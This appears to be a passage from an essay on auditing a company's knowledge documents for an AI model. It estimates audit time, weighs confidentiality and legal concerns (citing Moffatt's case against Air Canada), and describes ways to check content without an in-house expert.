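Checking the sample of 200 documents would take about 67 hours at 20 minutes each. The inventory could take longer, since 2,000 documents would take about 167 hours even at five minutes each. A small company might reasonably decide that this is too much time for an assistant that answers a few questions a day. It could still start with the 100 most-cited documents, which would take about eight hours to inventory and 33 to check. Deleting unused pages would also save time later, because no one would have to review them again.

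Confidentiality may justify keeping some documents from outside auditors, but it is a weaker reason to skip an audit, because an employee who already has permission to read the files can check them and report only the number and type of errors. A company may worry more about the audit report than the documents, because a written list of known errors could help a customer who sues. Lawyers should advise on how to handle such a list. But the tribunal in Moffatt's case held Air Canada responsible without requiring proof that the airline knew about the error, so skipping an audit would not necessarily protect a company. Correcting errors promptly would reduce both their number and the risk of keeping a list of them.

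The hardest objection to independent review is that the reviewer may not understand the subject. An auditor who has never repaired a photocopier can't tell whether a repair manual is right. The auditor can choose the sample and record the results, while an expert from another unit judges the content. The expert should answer each question before seeing the page, so that the page's wording doesn't influence the answer.

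When the only experts on a subject are the people who wrote the page, the auditor can compare the page with records of what happened. Repair records show whether technicians followed the manual and whether the machine broke down again, and the dates on complaints show how long replies took. Some documents, such as an emergency procedure nobody has had to use, have no such records. For those, the company would have to pay an outside specialist or run a drill.
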